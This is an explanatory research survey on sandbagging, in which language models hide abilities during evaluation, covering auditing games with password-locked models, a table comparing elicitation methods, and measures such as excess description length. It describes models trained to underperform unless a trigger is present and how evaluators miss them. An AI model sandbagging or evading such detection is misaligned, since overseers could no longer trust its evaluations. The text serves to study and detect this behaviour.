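*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could detect sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during an evaluation. A red team at AISI and its partners built five models, some of which underperformed unless a trigger was present. A blue team then had to identify the underperforming ones.

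The blue team used prompts, transcripts and measurements of the models' activations, but classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagging model and wrongly classified all three ordinary models as sandbagging. The red team had trained the sandbagging models to imitate a real weaker model, and had given some models harmless but suspicious habits, such as overusing double negatives.

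When the blue team could train the models, a single correct demonstration of the evaluation task fully restored the hidden performance of every sandbagging model. But ordinary models sometimes improved too, so improvement didn't reliably show that a model had been hiding its ability, and the team classified only two of five models correctly.

The type of training mattered. Training on demonstrations from tasks where the model wasn't sandbagging didn't remove the lock, and neither did general training against refusals. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password locks may be easier to remove than sandbagging that a model develops on its own.

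### Methods that fail on one model and work on another

Later results make fine-tuning look less dependable. Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) built two kinds of model for *The Elicitation Game*, a comparison of elicitation methods. One kind has an ordinary password lock. The other uses circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal activations on chosen inputs. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, tried several methods on versions of these models made from Mistral models, with these accuracies:

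| Method | Password lock, base | Password lock, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced opening | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five worked examples | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Random noise added to the weights | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
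| Training a few attention heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

On the password-locked models, forcing the opening words or adding five examples to the prompt beat both standard kinds of fine-tuning by a wide margin, without changing the weights. Fine-tuning probably did poorly here, despite the success of single demonstrations elsewhere, because Niyigaba and colleagues drew their demonstrations from multiple-choice questions, the format for which Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds of demonstrations. The results also varied a lot between runs. For full fine-tuning of the locked base model, the standard deviation over five runs was 17 points.

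The last method in the table changes only selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens. To choose them, Niyigaba and colleagues measure how strongly the outputs of different heads vary together, both when the model answers honestly and when it underperforms. They select the heads whose links to related heads weaken most.

One can also switch off the selected heads without training, which changes only the activations. Niyigaba and colleagues tested this on models prompted to answer badly. With such a prompt, Llama-3.3-70B scored 16.5% on MMLU. Adding five worked examples raised its score to 20%, and switching off the selected heads as well raised it to 47%. LoRA reached 74%. The five examples helped Qwen3-32B much more, raising its score from 27% to 73%, while LoRA reached only 57%.

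An evaluator who tried only worked examples would have missed most of Llama's ability, and one who tried only LoRA would have underestimated Qwen's. So if one method fails, even a usually strong one, that is limited evidence that the model lacks the ability.

### How natural are these locks?

A password lock is a simple rule that depends on one feature of the prompt. Natural failures may depend on context in more complicated ways, as Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge. Their locked models were also trained specifically on the hidden task, which may have made the ability unusually easy to bring back. The weak model learned by imitating the strong one, so even its poor answers gave reinforcement learning a useful signal. All of this could make their elicitation results too optimistic.

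Another concern is that fine-tuning a finished model may add only a superficial lock. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to apply sequences of simple functions to lists of numbers. Without the password, the models had to treat half of the 32 functions as if they did nothing. Unlocking these models still worked, but it took two to four times as many examples as unlocking models that were locked later.

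The ability behind a natural failure can also be easier to find than the ability behind a trained one. Olmo-3-7B already solved 42% of MATH500 without a forced "Okay", so ordinary sampling gave plenty of evidence of its ability. The larger Qwen2.5-Math model scored 0% under one chat template and 69% with the bare question, which is more like a locked model. But removing the template is a more obvious thing to try than guessing a password. Locked models show that a model can fail many times and still have a large hidden ability, but they don't show how often ordinary training produces such models.

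### Training ten parameters

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) tested how few parameters fine-tuning can change and still restore an ability. It trained small random selections of a model's parameters and froze the rest. Training between 10 and 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, still a tiny fraction of the model.

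Ten parameters at 16 bits each hold 160 bits, about as much as a ten-token prompt. That is very little room for a new skill, so the training probably made better use of something the model had already learned. A ten-token prompt might not be able to do the same, because it changes the model's computation in a different way.

Recovering half the gap between a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version also doesn't show that the model exceeded its default pass@k. If the pretrained model scores 20% and the fine-tuned one 80%, recovering half the gap means scoring 50%. The pretrained model's default pass@3 would already be about 50% if all the problems were equally hard. Some of the gap may also come from answer format.

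### Eliciting an ability or teaching it

With enough examples, fine-tuning can teach a model something new. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish this from elicitation, because both can start and end at the same scores. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren et al., 2026) proposes measuring how much useful information the model takes from the training data.

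For each training example, they record −log₂ of the probability that the model gave the correct answer before training on it. This is the number of bits needed to tell the model the answer, given what it already predicts. Excess description length (EDL) is

EDL = (sum of these costs over n examples) − n × (average cost on new examples after training).

Suppose a model guesses evenly on questions with four options, so its loss is two bits per question. Training eventually lowers the loss to 0.2 bits, which means the model gives the right answer a probability of 87%. If one example produces the whole improvement, only that example has a loss above the final 0.2 bits, and EDL is 1.8 bits. If the loss instead falls steadily over 1,000 examples, EDL is about 900 bits. The starting accuracy is the same in both cases, and so is the final accuracy.

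EDL doesn't count memorisation. If the labels are random, the model may memorise the training examples, but each new example still takes two bits to encode, so EDL stays near zero.

*Bits That Count* (2026) applied the measure to several model families, on tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning. A model that already had the relevant knowledge needed orders of magnitude less information to reach similar performance. Sometimes a few bits from a single example were enough to reach a large part of the model's best performance.

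A low EDL still doesn't prove that the model has a hidden skill. The first few examples may only teach the model to answer with a letter instead of a sentence, and Donoway and colleagues show that learning a format also causes an early drop in loss. EDL also depends on the training method, so an inefficient method could make an existing ability look as if it had to be taught.

### Sampling more or fine-tuning a little

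When a correct demonstration is available, light fine-tuning is often a much more efficient test than more sampling. If a locked model succeeds on average once in 100,000 default attempts, fine-tuning it on one demonstration might raise its success rate on new problems to nearly the unlocked level.

An evaluator can check whether the demonstration taught the model the ability by giving the same demonstration to a weaker model known to lack it. If both models improve equally, the likely cause is a better answer format or something they learned from the demonstration. If only the stronger model improves, and it does so on new problems unlike the one demonstrated, a hidden ability is more likely. The comparison is imperfect because a stronger model may also learn new things faster.

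Even a clear improvement after a small change to the weights doesn't prove that some prompt would have worked on the original weights. For a password-locked model, we know that one would have, because the password does. For an ordinary model, the change may have connected abilities that no prompt could connect. For example, the small transformer learned to count digits when its weights changed but not with a trained prefix.

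Nobody can supply a correct demonstration for an open conjecture. One could train Astra on proofs of related theorems, but that might teach it new methods. Failure after this training would also show little, because Greenblatt and colleagues and Taylor and colleagues both found that demonstrations from outside the locked tasks were poor at restoring a hidden ability.
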